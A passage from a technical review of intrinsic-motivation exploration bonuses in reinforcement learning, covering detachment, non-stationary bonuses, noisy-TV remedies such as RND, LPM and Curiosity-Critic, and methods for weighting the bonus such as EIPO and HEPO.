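An agent that stored a separate value for every square wouldn't forget the West maze, and its values there would still lead it to the unexplored half. A neural network uses the same weights for both mazes, so a long period of training in the East maze can overwrite what it learned about the West, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent then has to find its way through the West maze again without the bonus that guided it the first time.

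Letting the bonus grow back slowly may not help, because the agent could repeat the same cycle. A large memory of past experience could prevent the forgetting, but only if it keeps the old data long enough. In Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues instead give the agent an archive of the places it has visited and how to reach them. The agent picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, then explores with random actions and adds any new places to the archive.

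The archive also depends on good features. Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells by shrinking each one to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. If the cells are too fine, the archive fills with near-duplicates, and if they are too coarse, new places are grouped with old ones. With cells based on these images, Go-Explore averaged about 43,800 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, versus about 11,500 for the best agents with curiosity bonuses. When the cells instead recorded the player's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to about 666,000.

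These results don't prove that detachment limited the other agents, because Go-Explore had the big advantage of restoring saved game states during training. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) still treats detachment as a hypothesis, and one of its experiments suggests a different problem. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, and an agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames. In 18 of 20 runs, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though grasping was among the actions with the highest remaining bonus. Since the bonus had not run out, the agent's random exploratory actions more likely kept spoiling a precise movement, which Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment.

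In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested one part of the remedy, exploring further after reaching a chosen state, by turning it on and off within the same algorithm. Agents reached more varied states with it on. This supports Go-Explore's method, but it doesn't show how often detachment occurs. A designer can look for detachment by recording when the agent last visited each region. A region the agent abandoned while still finding new states there is a warning sign.

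### Why a changing bonus is hard to learn from

Osband and colleagues object that count bonuses give the agent no fixed target to learn, and this problem arises even in a single room. Suppose the agent stays in the side room and collects the count bonus at every step, with λ at 1 and γ at 0.95. The bonus starts at 0.5 and shrinks with each visit, so the discounted total of future bonuses is about 5.3, compared with 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 if the bonus stayed constant. After 96 more visits, the total is less than 2. The room looks the same throughout, so the value network has to output different values for the same input at different times.

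The out-of-date values also spread, because the estimate for the hallway depends on the one for the side room and stays too high until the agent has updated both. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus persists in the agent's value estimates after the agent has collected it, and that learning a target that keeps changing takes more data. With ICM, the bonus changes both because the forward model improves and because the features it predicts change.

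Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, argue that count-based bonuses are hard to learn from because the agent can't see the visit counts they depend on. They compare this to a task whose rewards differ between odd and even steps. An agent that doesn't know which kind of step it is on can't learn the best policy from its current observation alone.

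Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose including the visit counts, or a summary of them, in the agent's input. A side room after 4 visits and the same room after 100 are then different states, each with a fixed bonus. This gives the agent many more states to learn about, but they expected neural networks to handle extra states better than changing rewards. In their experiments, the extra input improved exploration with several kinds of bonus, including in three-dimensional environments and computer-generated mazes.

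Another option is to estimate the value of the bonus separately from the value of the task reward, so that changes in one don't disturb the other. The evidence is mixed. Separate estimates helped in Yuan and colleagues' fixed maze, but when Burda and colleagues tested RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a single estimate did slightly better as long as both kinds of reward stopped counting at the end of the episode.

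## Keeping random noise from attracting the agent

Prediction-error bonuses are the most vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. RND, disagreement and learning progress avoid some of the error that noise causes, but each can fail in a different way.

### Why surprise never falls to zero

Suppose the agent's model gives probability q(s′) to the next observation, s′. The surprise of that observation is −log q(s′), which is zero if the model was certain of it and grows as the probability shrinks. If p is the true distribution of the next observation, the average surprise is

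E[−log q(s′)] = H(p) + D_KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, is the average surprise for a model that knows the true probabilities. The second term measures how far the agent's model is from those probabilities, and it is the only part that learning can reduce. With a perfect model it is zero, so the bonus equals the entropy.

If an agent has a perfect model, its average surprise equals the entropy of what it observes. A corridor that always leads to the same place has an entropy of 0 bits, a coin toss 1, a die roll 2.6, and a TV that jumps randomly to one of 30 channels 4.9. A screen of 84 by 84 pixels, each randomly black or white, has 7,056 bits, so an agent rewarded only for surprise would watch the screen. More training doesn't help, because it removes the bonus from everything except the noise.

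ICM's squared errors behave the same way. On average, they equal the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average, and only the gap shrinks as the model learns.

Burda and colleagues point out that missing information has the same effect as randomness, even in a world that isn't random. In a card game, for example, the order of the deck is fixed after the shuffle, but a player who can't see the next card can't predict it.

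### Noise the agent can switch on

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2022) distinguishes noise that is independent of what the agent does from noise that depends on the agent's state and noise that depends on its action.

Grain in a camera image is independent noise. It adds the same average amount to the bonus everywhere, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another, at least if episodes have a fixed length. It can still hide the differences in the bonus that should guide the agent. A wall showing random static is state-dependent noise, since the agent has to go to the wall and stay there to collect the bonus. A TV remote produces action-dependent noise. If the remote works everywhere, the agent can collect the bonus wherever it is.

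ICM's features can filter out noise the agent can't influence, but they offer less protection when the agent can change a TV's picture with a remote control. The features are trained to help infer the agent's actions, and a change in the picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so they may encode the TV.

### A TV in a maze and a doorway in a game

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in the games they studied, so they built a test for it. They put a TV in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent still received its task reward for reaching the goal. The TV drastically slowed learning with both ICM's features and random features. But with long enough training, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

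Some of Burda and colleagues' agents got away from the noisy TV, but later accounts often leave this out. Jarrett and colleagues, for example, describe agents as stuck "indefinitely" around a noisy TV. Burda and colleagues don't explain why some of their agents got away. A likely reason is that, at their bonus weight, the goal was worth more than the TV, so an agent that reached the goal a few times by luck could learn to prefer it.

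Burda and colleagues also ran into the problem by accident in their experiments with RND. To find out how much the fixed target contributed, they trained another agent to predict the random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action, keeping the rest of the method the same. As in the Atari benchmark, the games used sticky actions, meaning they sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

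In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with this prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether an extra step would leave it in the same room or take it into the next one. A repeated step in the middle of a room moves the character by a few pixels, but at the boundary it can replace the whole screen. The agent scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND.

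Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye*, where the scores were 33, 105 and 8,666. But in *Venture*, the prediction-error agent scored 1,712 while the agent with no bonus scored zero, so the same bonus can be very useful in a game where the agent can't collect so much of it without making progress.

The two-room result suggests that agents can trap themselves with sticky actions, because an agent can control where it is when an action repeats, even though it can't control when that happens. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, reasoning that the randomness doesn't depend on the policy.

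### Why endless new images defeat RND

RND avoids the two-room trap because its target is fixed. The agent may not be able to predict which room it will see next, but it has seen both rooms many times, and its predictor network has learned the right output for each. A TV with 30 still pictures would eventually stop attracting the agent for the same reason.

A screen of random pixels, by contrast, practically never shows the agent the same image twice, since even 200 black-or-white pixels allow about 10^60 images. The fixed target removes the error due to randomness but not the error due to a lack of data, and here the agent can never collect enough data. The bonus fades only if the predictor learns to imitate the target on noise in general.

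Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. They measured a model's error in predicting the left half, which is about 7 before training. With an RND bonus computed from the pixel patterns, the error was still 6.84 after 35,000 steps, and the agent spent only 1% of its last 5,000 steps in the left half. Computing the bonus from the agent's position instead reduced the error to 2.22. But a designer can make this change only if they know which part of the observation is noise.

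Disagreement between several models has a similar weakness. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested disagreement and RND bonuses in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action replaced about half of the agent's view with random numbers. In these tests, however, disagreement performed well, while RND performed badly.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues then added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the screen with random photographs, and both bonuses failed. In *Super Mario Bros.*, disagreement did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suggest that both methods fail when the trap contains too many new images. A method's success with one noisy TV is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another.

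### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy is to predict how noisy each outcome will be and subtract that from the error. A network with two outputs predicts the average next observation, μ, and its variance, σ². For a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel, the bonus is

b = (s′ − μ)² − ησ²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. For a fair coin, σ² is 0.25, the same as the squared error on every toss, so with η at 1 the bonus is zero.

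The network learns both outputs by minimizing

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + κ log σ²

A larger σ² makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best compromise is a σ² equal to the average squared error divided by κ. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call κ the uncertainty budget. The network predicts the right amount of noise when κ is 1 and a tenth of that amount when κ is 10.

In the grid worlds, the TV hardly affected agents with this bonus. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they did much better with the TV than agents with any other bonus. But without the TV, RND and ICM did better, probably because Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agents predicted raw pixels.

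The settings matter a lot in some environments. In a grid world with η at 1, an agent with κ at 0.1 found 100 new states without the TV and 92 with it. With κ at 1, it found 85 without the TV and only 5 with it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent that travelled farthest without the TV had η at 2 and κ at 10, and covered a distance of 1,092. With the TV, the same settings gave the worst result of the five combinations tested, 451, because under the formula they subtract only a fifth of the noise. A designer who tuned the bonus in a noise-free environment would therefore have picked the settings most vulnerable to noise.

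The Atari game *Bank Heist* has its own version of the noisy TV. The player drives through a maze and robs banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car leaves the maze and re-enters. The player's dynamite also explodes at times that are hard to predict. An agent with only ICM's bonus learned to keep leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the predicted noise in ICM's feature space, the agent avoided this trap.

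The version that predicted pixels found a different strategy. It didn't rob any banks, so the police never chased it and it was free to explore. Two of its five runs explored the maze well, two did extremely well, and one stopped exploring. The measure used was the area the car covered, so this counts as a success, even though an agent that never robs a bank plays *Bank Heist* badly.

Subtracting noise also can't isolate what the agent still has to learn. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, divides the expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from the world, bias is how far the model is off on average across the datasets it could have been trained on, and variance is the error that depends on which data it got. A curious agent should seek only the variance. Subtracting even a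 perfect estimate of the noise would leave the bias in the bonus, so an agent whose model is too simple could still get stuck in one place.

The network can also make the opposite mistake and treat a regular but difficult pattern as noise. It fits σ² to whatever errors it is making, including errors it could still learn to avoid, so such a pattern may earn no bonus. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the separation isn't guaranteed to be clean, and that noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent most needs a good bonus.

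### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues instead ask whether an outcome makes sense afterwards. Suppose you bet on a six and lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but you can infer that the die landed on a number from 1 to 5, and given that fact the loss is exactly what you would expect. You have nothing to learn from another bet. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't make this inference, and might learn something by betting again.

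Their method has three parts:

1. A generator network looks at the state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces a summary of whatever was unpredictable, such as the roll of the die.
2. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this summary.
3. A third network estimates how much the summary reveals about the state and action.

The bonus is the reconstruction error plus the third network's estimate. Without that estimate, the generator could copy the outcome into the summary, so the reconstruction would always be perfect and the agent would never get a bonus. Including the estimate pushes the generator to put only what the agent couldn't have predicted into the summary.

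Jarrett and colleagues added this method to BYOL-Explore, an agent with a prediction-error bonus that learns its own features. They tested it in a maze with four checkpoints and no task reward. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, the hindsight version and RND all reached every checkpoint. When the moving blocks in the maze took random paths, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two checkpoints, while the other two agents still explored everything.

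The agents differed most when they could trigger the noise themselves. Whenever an agent chose to do nothing, a layer of random pixels covered its view. BYOL-Explore quickly settled on this action and kept choosing it. RND also performed much worse, but the hindsight version did as well as it had without noise.

In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress with its curiosity bonus alone and only slightly more when it also received task reward. The hindsight version found most of the rooms in both cases. Without sticky actions, the hindsight version did about as well as the original BYOL-Explore. These results come from three runs per setting. The hindsight version also did better on most of the games in a broader test of ten hard Atari games, but that test used only one run per game.

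Jarrett and colleagues proved that the bonus falls to zero, assuming the networks can represent the environment exactly and training finds the best solution. In practice, the reconstruction error became very small without reaching zero, and the summaries contained some information the agent could have predicted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the room number determines much of the screen, so a summary that reveals only the room may let the network reconstruct most of the outcome. The agent would then get too little bonus for a room it hasn't yet learned to predict.

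### Rewarding learning progress

A bonus based on learning progress doesn't require estimating the noise, at least in principle. If the model's error is the same before and after training, there was nothing to learn and the bonus is zero, however large the error is.

If progress is measured by comparing the error on one observation before and after training on it, the agent gets a bonus even for pure noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, the coin lands on heads (1), and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, which counts as progress. If the next toss is tails, training moves the prediction back down and the error on that toss falls too. The agent can keep getting bonuses this way indefinitely without learning anything about the coin.

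Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by comparing each new error with an average. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a second network to predict how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

b = (predicted log error before the update) − (actual log error now)

For a coin whose odds the model has already learned, both terms are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero. Because the bonus uses the logarithms of the errors, it depends on the proportion by which the error falls, so halving a small error gives the same bonus as halving a large one.

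Hou and colleagues first tested LPM's bonus on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus reached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' bonus took about 400 steps, and until then it differed between the two kinds. The bonus from EDT, an episodic novelty method, stayed higher for the random pairs.

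In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM visited the most when one wall showed static (1,434) and when doing nothing produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead, with 1,276.

Another test used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table shows what share of 100 combinations of position and speed the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

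| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM's performance fell least when Hou and colleagues added noise, but without noise it was well behind ICM and disagreement. Its lead over disagreement with noise is also uncertain, since its results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. ICM would be expected to collapse as it did if its features don't filter out noise that the agent switches on. A simpler bonus may work better when the environment is known to be almost deterministic.

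Hou and colleagues report that LPM, combined with task reward, scored best in four of six Atari tests. In *Space Invaders*, adding actions that produced random photographs lowered LPM's score by 3.9%. EME, another episodic bonus, scored highest without the photographs but lost its entire score when they were added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed more than 40 million.

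Hou and colleagues also prove that, if the noise is independent and normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, the bonus is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero when the information gain is zero. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that a higher bonus means more information. The proof also averages over all the settings the model might have had, whereas the actual method learns an average from the recent errors of a single network.

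LPM would probably struggle with anything its model is slow to start learning. If the model needs thousands of examples before its error falls at all, the agent gets no bonus for collecting them. The agent could also earn a bonus repeatedly by relearning what its network had forgotten.

### Learning how much error will remain

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic averages the error after an update, rather than before it as LPM does. At each step, the model makes a prediction and then trains on the actual observation. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the error that remains after this training. The bonus is the model's original error minus the critic's estimate.

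The critic can learn faster than the model because it only has to learn how predictable a cell is, not what the cell looks like. In the grid of fixed and random patterns, its estimate for the random half was within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning for the bonus, which gives the critic more data to correct the estimate.

The table shows the model's final error on the fixed patterns, averaged over five runs, and how much of the last part of training the agent spent in that half of the grid.

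| Bonus | Final error | Time in the fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND, from images | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Progress on a single observation | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND, from position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 | 95% |

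Curiosity-Critic performed almost as well as an agent that knew the exact amount of noise. Random movement also beat several of the bonuses, including the one for progress on a single observation. Bhaskara and Wang note that random movement has an advantage here because the agent starts next to the fixed half and no walls block it.

The paper attributes the poor result for visit counts to the time the agent wasted on random cells. That can't be the whole explanation, because this agent spent more time in the fixed half than the agent that moved at random, yet its model's error was more than twice as high. The lookup-table version of Curiosity-Critic spent only 32% of its time in the fixed half and still did very well. The model trained on one observation at a time, so the order of the visits probably mattered too.

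The grid also makes the noise unusually easy to subtract. If every pixel is randomly 0 or 1 and the model predicts 0.5, each pixel is off by exactly 0.5, so the total error is the same for every random image. With most other noise, the total error varies. If it is 6 half the time and 8 the other half, and the critic correctly predicts the average of 7, the bonus should average zero. But Bhaskara and Wang replace negative bonuses with zero, so it would average 0.5 and the noise would still attract the agent.

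Another weakness is that the critic learns from the model's current errors, but it should estimate the error that will remain at the end of training. If a cell is learnable but the model improves only slightly with each update, the critic will predict a high remaining error and the bonus will be small. Curiosity-Critic therefore shares LPM's difficulty with things that are slow to learn. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested it in a larger environment or with a task reward.

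### Learnable but useless detail

All four remedies try to separate what the agent can learn from what it can't, but none of them identifies what is useful for the task. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the fixed patterns are arbitrary, and an agent that memorizes them counts as successful because the aim is an accurate model. If the agent's task were to find an exit, memorizing the patterns would be a distraction.

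Suppose a TV repeats a film of 100,000 frames, and the agent's model needs ten viewings to learn it. The agent can then earn a bonus for watching for a million steps. With 100 different films, it could earn the bonus for 100 million steps, which is longer than many training runs. Unlike the bonus for static, this one would eventually run out, but that helps little if training ends first.

None of these experiments varied the amount of learnable but irrelevant detail, so they don't show how serious the problem is in practice. A designer could test for it by adding two screens to the training environment, one showing static and the other a long, fixed film. If the agent ignores the static but keeps watching the film, its bonus is robust to noise but still rewards learning details that are irrelevant to the task.

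## Setting the weight of the bonus

Whether an agent keeps watching a long film or leaves to look for the exit depends largely on the bonus weight, λ.

### When the agent abandons its task

Suppose a task reward of 1 is 20 steps away and γ is 0.99, so the reward is worth 0.99^19, or about 0.83. A source next to the agent gives a bonus of 1 per step forever, weighted by λ. Staying there is worth λ/(1 − 0.99) = 100λ, so the agent abandons the task once λ exceeds about 0.008.

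A fading bonus is less dangerous. If the source gives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit, the discounted total of all future bonuses is about 16.4λ at first, so staying forever beats leaving at once only if λ exceeds about 0.05. This threshold rises to about 0.11 after 100 visits and about 0.83 after 10,000.

But the agent can also stay for a while and then leave. Each step of delay reduces the task reward's value by 1%, or about 0.008, so the best policy is to stay as long as the next bonus exceeds that. With λ at 0.05 the agent stays for 36 steps, with λ at 0.1 for about 150, and with λ at 1 for about 14,700. Doubling the weight quadruples the delay, and if the episode ends first, the agent never gets to its task.

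Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested a similar choice in a small grid. The agent earned a task reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top, but it could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. Dots appeared in new random places along the bottom corridor in every episode, so the corridor kept producing an RND bonus. The agent with the bonus collected less task reward than an agent without it.

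The weight λ can also be too small. Suppose every move in the first example has a penalty of 0.01, standing still has none, and each new square gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit. The agent gains from moving to a new square only if λ is above 0.01. The penalties also reduce the value of reaching the distant task reward to about 0.64, so the agent stays at the constant source forever if λ is above 0.0064. So no fixed weight both makes the agent explore and lets it leave the source.

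### Why one weight does not transfer

The threshold depends on how distant and how large the task reward is. If the reward in the first example is 200 steps away instead of 20, the threshold falls from 0.008 to about 0.0014. Long tasks therefore need a smaller weight, although agents are also most likely to need a bonus in those tasks. If the designer awards 10 points for the same achievement instead of 1, the threshold rises tenfold.

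The right weight also depends on how the agent computes the bonus. In the hallway with 100 visits, the count bonus was 0.1 and the information gain was 0.005, so switching from the count bonus to information gain at the same λ would make the bonus 20 times smaller. ICM and RND add up squared errors over all features, so doubling the number of features roughly doubles the bonus.

Chen and colleagues tried five weights in each of six Atari games, with the bonus ranging from much smaller than the task reward to much larger. The bonus and task reward were about equal at a weight of 5 in *Venture* and 388 in *Enduro*. No ratio of bonus to task reward worked well in all six games. A bonus about equal to the task reward greatly improved RND's score in *James Bond* but lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*.

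How hard a game is to explore did not predict the best weight either. In *James Bond*, agents did better when the bonus was larger than the task reward than when it was much smaller, even though the game is considered easy to explore, which would suggest a small weight.

Some researchers still leave the weight out. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds its bonus directly to the task reward, which amounts to a λ of 1. The balance between the two then depends on whatever units the bonus has.

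### Rescaling and clipping

The usual fix is to put the bonus on a standard scale. In their RND experiments, Burda and colleagues divided it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of bonuses, which removes differences in scale between games. They then gave task reward a coefficient of 2 and the bonus a coefficient of 1, equivalent to a λ of 0.5.

Rescaling can also prevent the fading that a good bonus depends on, as it can in VIME. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) subtracts the average from each batch of ICM errors, divides by the standard deviation, and replaces negative results with zero. Errors between 0.9 and 1.1 then give the same bonuses as errors between 0.009 and 0.011. With a fixed weight, the bonus in the paper's experiments stayed roughly constant throughout training.

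*Adventurer* (2025) describes a formula meant to match the scale of the task reward as well. It subtracts the average bonus, adds the average task reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the bonus. Until the agent finds task reward, the adjusted bonus averages zero, so the agent is penalized for visiting states that are less novel than average. The method still includes a weight the designer must set.

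The task reward may need rescaling too. Burda and colleagues clipped it to between −1 and 1 so that large scores wouldn't outweigh the bonus. But clipping makes a reward of 5 count the same as one of 500, and an agent may then collect small rewards instead of working towards a big one.

Chen and colleagues instead divided the task reward by a running standard deviation. In *James Bond*, this raised RND's score from 3,972 to 13,474, about the same as without a bonus (13,416), so most of the harm from the bonus there came from the difference in scale between the two rewards. In *Elevator Action*, the same change raised the score only from 9,778 to 12,121, while an agent without a bonus scored 45,704.

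### Separate discount factors

Separate discount factors let the designer make distant task rewards more valuable without also raising the value of an endless bonus. Suppose a task reward of 1 is 500 steps away. Raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its value from about 0.007 to 0.61, while the value of a bonus still discounted at 0.99 stays the same. Using two discount factors requires the agent to estimate the value of each reward separately.

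Burda and colleagues found that raising the task reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Performance fell when they also raised the bonus's discount factor to 0.999, even though agents trained on the bonus alone had found more rooms at that value. A likely reason is that a lasting bonus is worth ten times as much at 0.999 as at 0.99, although dividing by the standard deviation of the summed bonuses should offset some of this.

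The size of these effects is uncertain. The comparison used five runs per setting, and when Burda and colleagues repeated the best setting with ten new runs, the results differed greatly. They suggested that a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, can determine the result of a whole run. Changes to their code may also have contributed.

### Reducing the weight over time

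Another fix is to start with a high weight and reduce it on a schedule. Suppose λ starts at 0.05 in the example with the constant source and falls linearly to zero over a million steps. It stays above 0.008 for the first 840,000 steps, so the agent could spend most of its training at the source. A faster schedule would let the agent leave sooner, but might also remove the bonus before the agent had found the task reward.

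Chen and colleagues found that a linear schedule improved on a constant weight overall. But in some games, their automatic method gave the bonus more weight late in training, when a schedule that always reduces the weight would have given it less. In *Carnival*, this coincided with a jump in the score.

Changing λ also takes time to affect the agent's behaviour, because its value estimates still include bonuses at the old weight. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* avoids this by keeping one estimate, Q, for the task reward and another, U, for the bonus. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

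Q + κU

where κ does the job of λ. Setting κ to zero ends the pursuit of bonuses immediately. The two estimates still describe the policy the agent followed under the old weight, so it may need more training to reach its best performance on the task. The designer also has to choose κ, or a rule for changing it.

### How EIPO adjusts the weight

Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight according to how much task reward the bonus is costing the agent. Let J(π) be the mixed objective, as before, and T(π) the discounted task reward alone. EIPO has four parts:

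1. The constraint. EIPO looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those that achieve the highest possible T(π). In the example with the constant source, this rules out staying at the source, which yields no task reward. The bonus can only decide between policies that are equally good at the task.
2. The reference policy. Nobody knows the highest possible T(π) in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy, π_T, on task reward alone and uses its performance instead.
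3. The Lagrange multiplier. This is a number, α, that sets a price on breaking the constraint. The mixed policy maximizes J(π) + α[T(π) − T(π_T)], which is the same as training it on (1 + α) times the task reward plus λ times the bonus. If the mixed policy collects less task reward than π_T, α rises, and if it collects more, α falls.
4. The alternating policies. Only one policy acts at a time. While π_T collects data, EIPO mainly improves the mixed policy, and while the mixed policy collects data, it mainly improves π_T. It switches when the current stage stops making progress, and updates α each time it finishes a stage of improving the mixed policy.

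The effective weight of the bonus is therefore λ/(1 + α). If λ is 0.05 and a source yields 1 per step, the agent leaves the source once α exceeds about 5.

In the grid with the dots, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, which gave the bonus more weight. α levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO collected more task reward than both RND and the agent without a bonus. The agent without a bonus may have failed to find the spot in some runs.

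### Results in 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 61 games, with at least five runs per method in each, and estimated how often a run of one method would beat a run of another in the same game. RND beat training without a bonus about half the time (49%). EIPO, which used the same RND bonus, beat training without a bonus 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 67%. It also beat the linear schedule 59% of the time.

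The table shows average scores in some of the games. The last three columns all include the rescaled task reward.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, task reward rescaled | RND, weight reduced over time | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
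| Yars' Revenge | 92,556 | 73,411 | 85,852 | 77,850 | 149,710 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| Asterix | 14,313 | 14,113 | 16,873 | 20,078 | 12,472 |

Chen and colleagues' main examples are *Montezuma's Revenge*, where RND helped, and *James Bond*, where it hurt. EIPO did well in both, but so did RND with a rescaled task reward, so these two games are weak evidence for the constraint. *Star Gunner*, *Yars' Revenge* and *Elevator Action* are much better evidence, because in all three, RND with only the rescaling still scored lower than the agent without a bonus.

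Chen and colleagues also report that EIPO matched or beat training without a bonus in every game. The average scores don't quite support this, since EIPO scored more than 10% lower in *Gopher*, *Asterix* and *Amidar*.

EIPO also lost some of the bonus's benefit in games where the bonus helped. For the 30 games that Chen and colleagues list as better with RND than without a bonus, they divided each method's improvement over random play by that of PPO without a bonus. The median ratio was 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND. The mean was slightly higher for EIPO, but *Montezuma's Revenge* dominates it because PPO scored only 0.2 points there.

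In the six games where RND was tested with five weights, EIPO did better than RND even when RND used the best of the five for each game. Chen and colleagues infer that changing the weight during training matters, since a good constant weight would otherwise have been enough. This is plausible, but EIPO also trains two policies on each other's data, which could account for some of the improvement.

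### What the approximation gives up

If EIPO could enforce its constraint exactly, its best policy would also be best for the task. In practice it compares the mixed policy with π_T, which may be far from optimal. If neither policy has found any task reward, the difference in their task reward is zero and α does not change.

The calculations also assume that the two policies are similar, because each learns from data the other collected. EIPO corrects for differences in the policies' action probabilities, but not in which places they visit. The assumption is weakest when the bonus distracts the agent, since one policy then stays at the source of the bonus while the other heads for the task reward.

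Keeping the two policies close together isn't enough to produce EIPO's results. An earlier method that does this without EIPO's constraint did no better overall than RND with a rescaled task reward, and it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

EIPO also can't switch the bonus off completely, because λ/(1 + α) never reaches zero. Chen and colleagues reported less consistent gains when they replaced RND with ICM and kept the same settings for α. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM gives a high bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the damage in that game but still performed poorly in *Enduro*. The starting value of α and how fast it changes may therefore need retuning for each kind of bonus.

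### Automatic methods since EIPO

Two members of the same group later changed the reference policy. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) propose HEPO, which requires the mixed policy to collect at least as much task reward as a policy trained on the extra reward alone. Both policies collect data in every round, so HEPO needs no rule for switching between them. When Lee and colleagues made HEPO alternate as EIPO does, its performance dropped partway through training. They suspect that data from one policy had become too different from what the other would have collected.

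Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on 29 simulated robot tasks, where the extra reward came from hints written by people, such as a reward for moving a hand towards a handle. EIPO did better than training on task reward alone, but no better than training on the hints alone. HEPO beat training on the hints alone 62% of the time. In the three tasks where they varied the weight λ, a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards was sensitive to λ, while HEPO worked well over a wide range.

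A policy trained only on hints is a much safer reference for HEPO than one trained only on curiosity. A curiosity-only policy may keep watching a screen and collect no task reward, in which case any mixed policy satisfies HEPO's constraint. α then falls to zero and HEPO maximizes the ordinary sum of task reward and bonus, which gives no protection against distraction.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO with an RND bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it beat EIPO and, with a fifth of the data, matched the published result of PPO with RND. But curiosity alone already earns points in that game, so a test in *Elevator Action* would be more informative.

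Nguyen and Nguyen's method, ACWI, gives each state its own weight. The agent's reward is

r + cw(s)b

where c is a fixed overall strength and w(s) is a number between 0.1 and 2 that a small network computes from the state s. The network learns to make the weighted bonus high where high task returns follow, and a penalty keeps w(s) close to 1 unless the data support a change. In principle, the agent can then be curious about a room with a key and ignore a room with a television.

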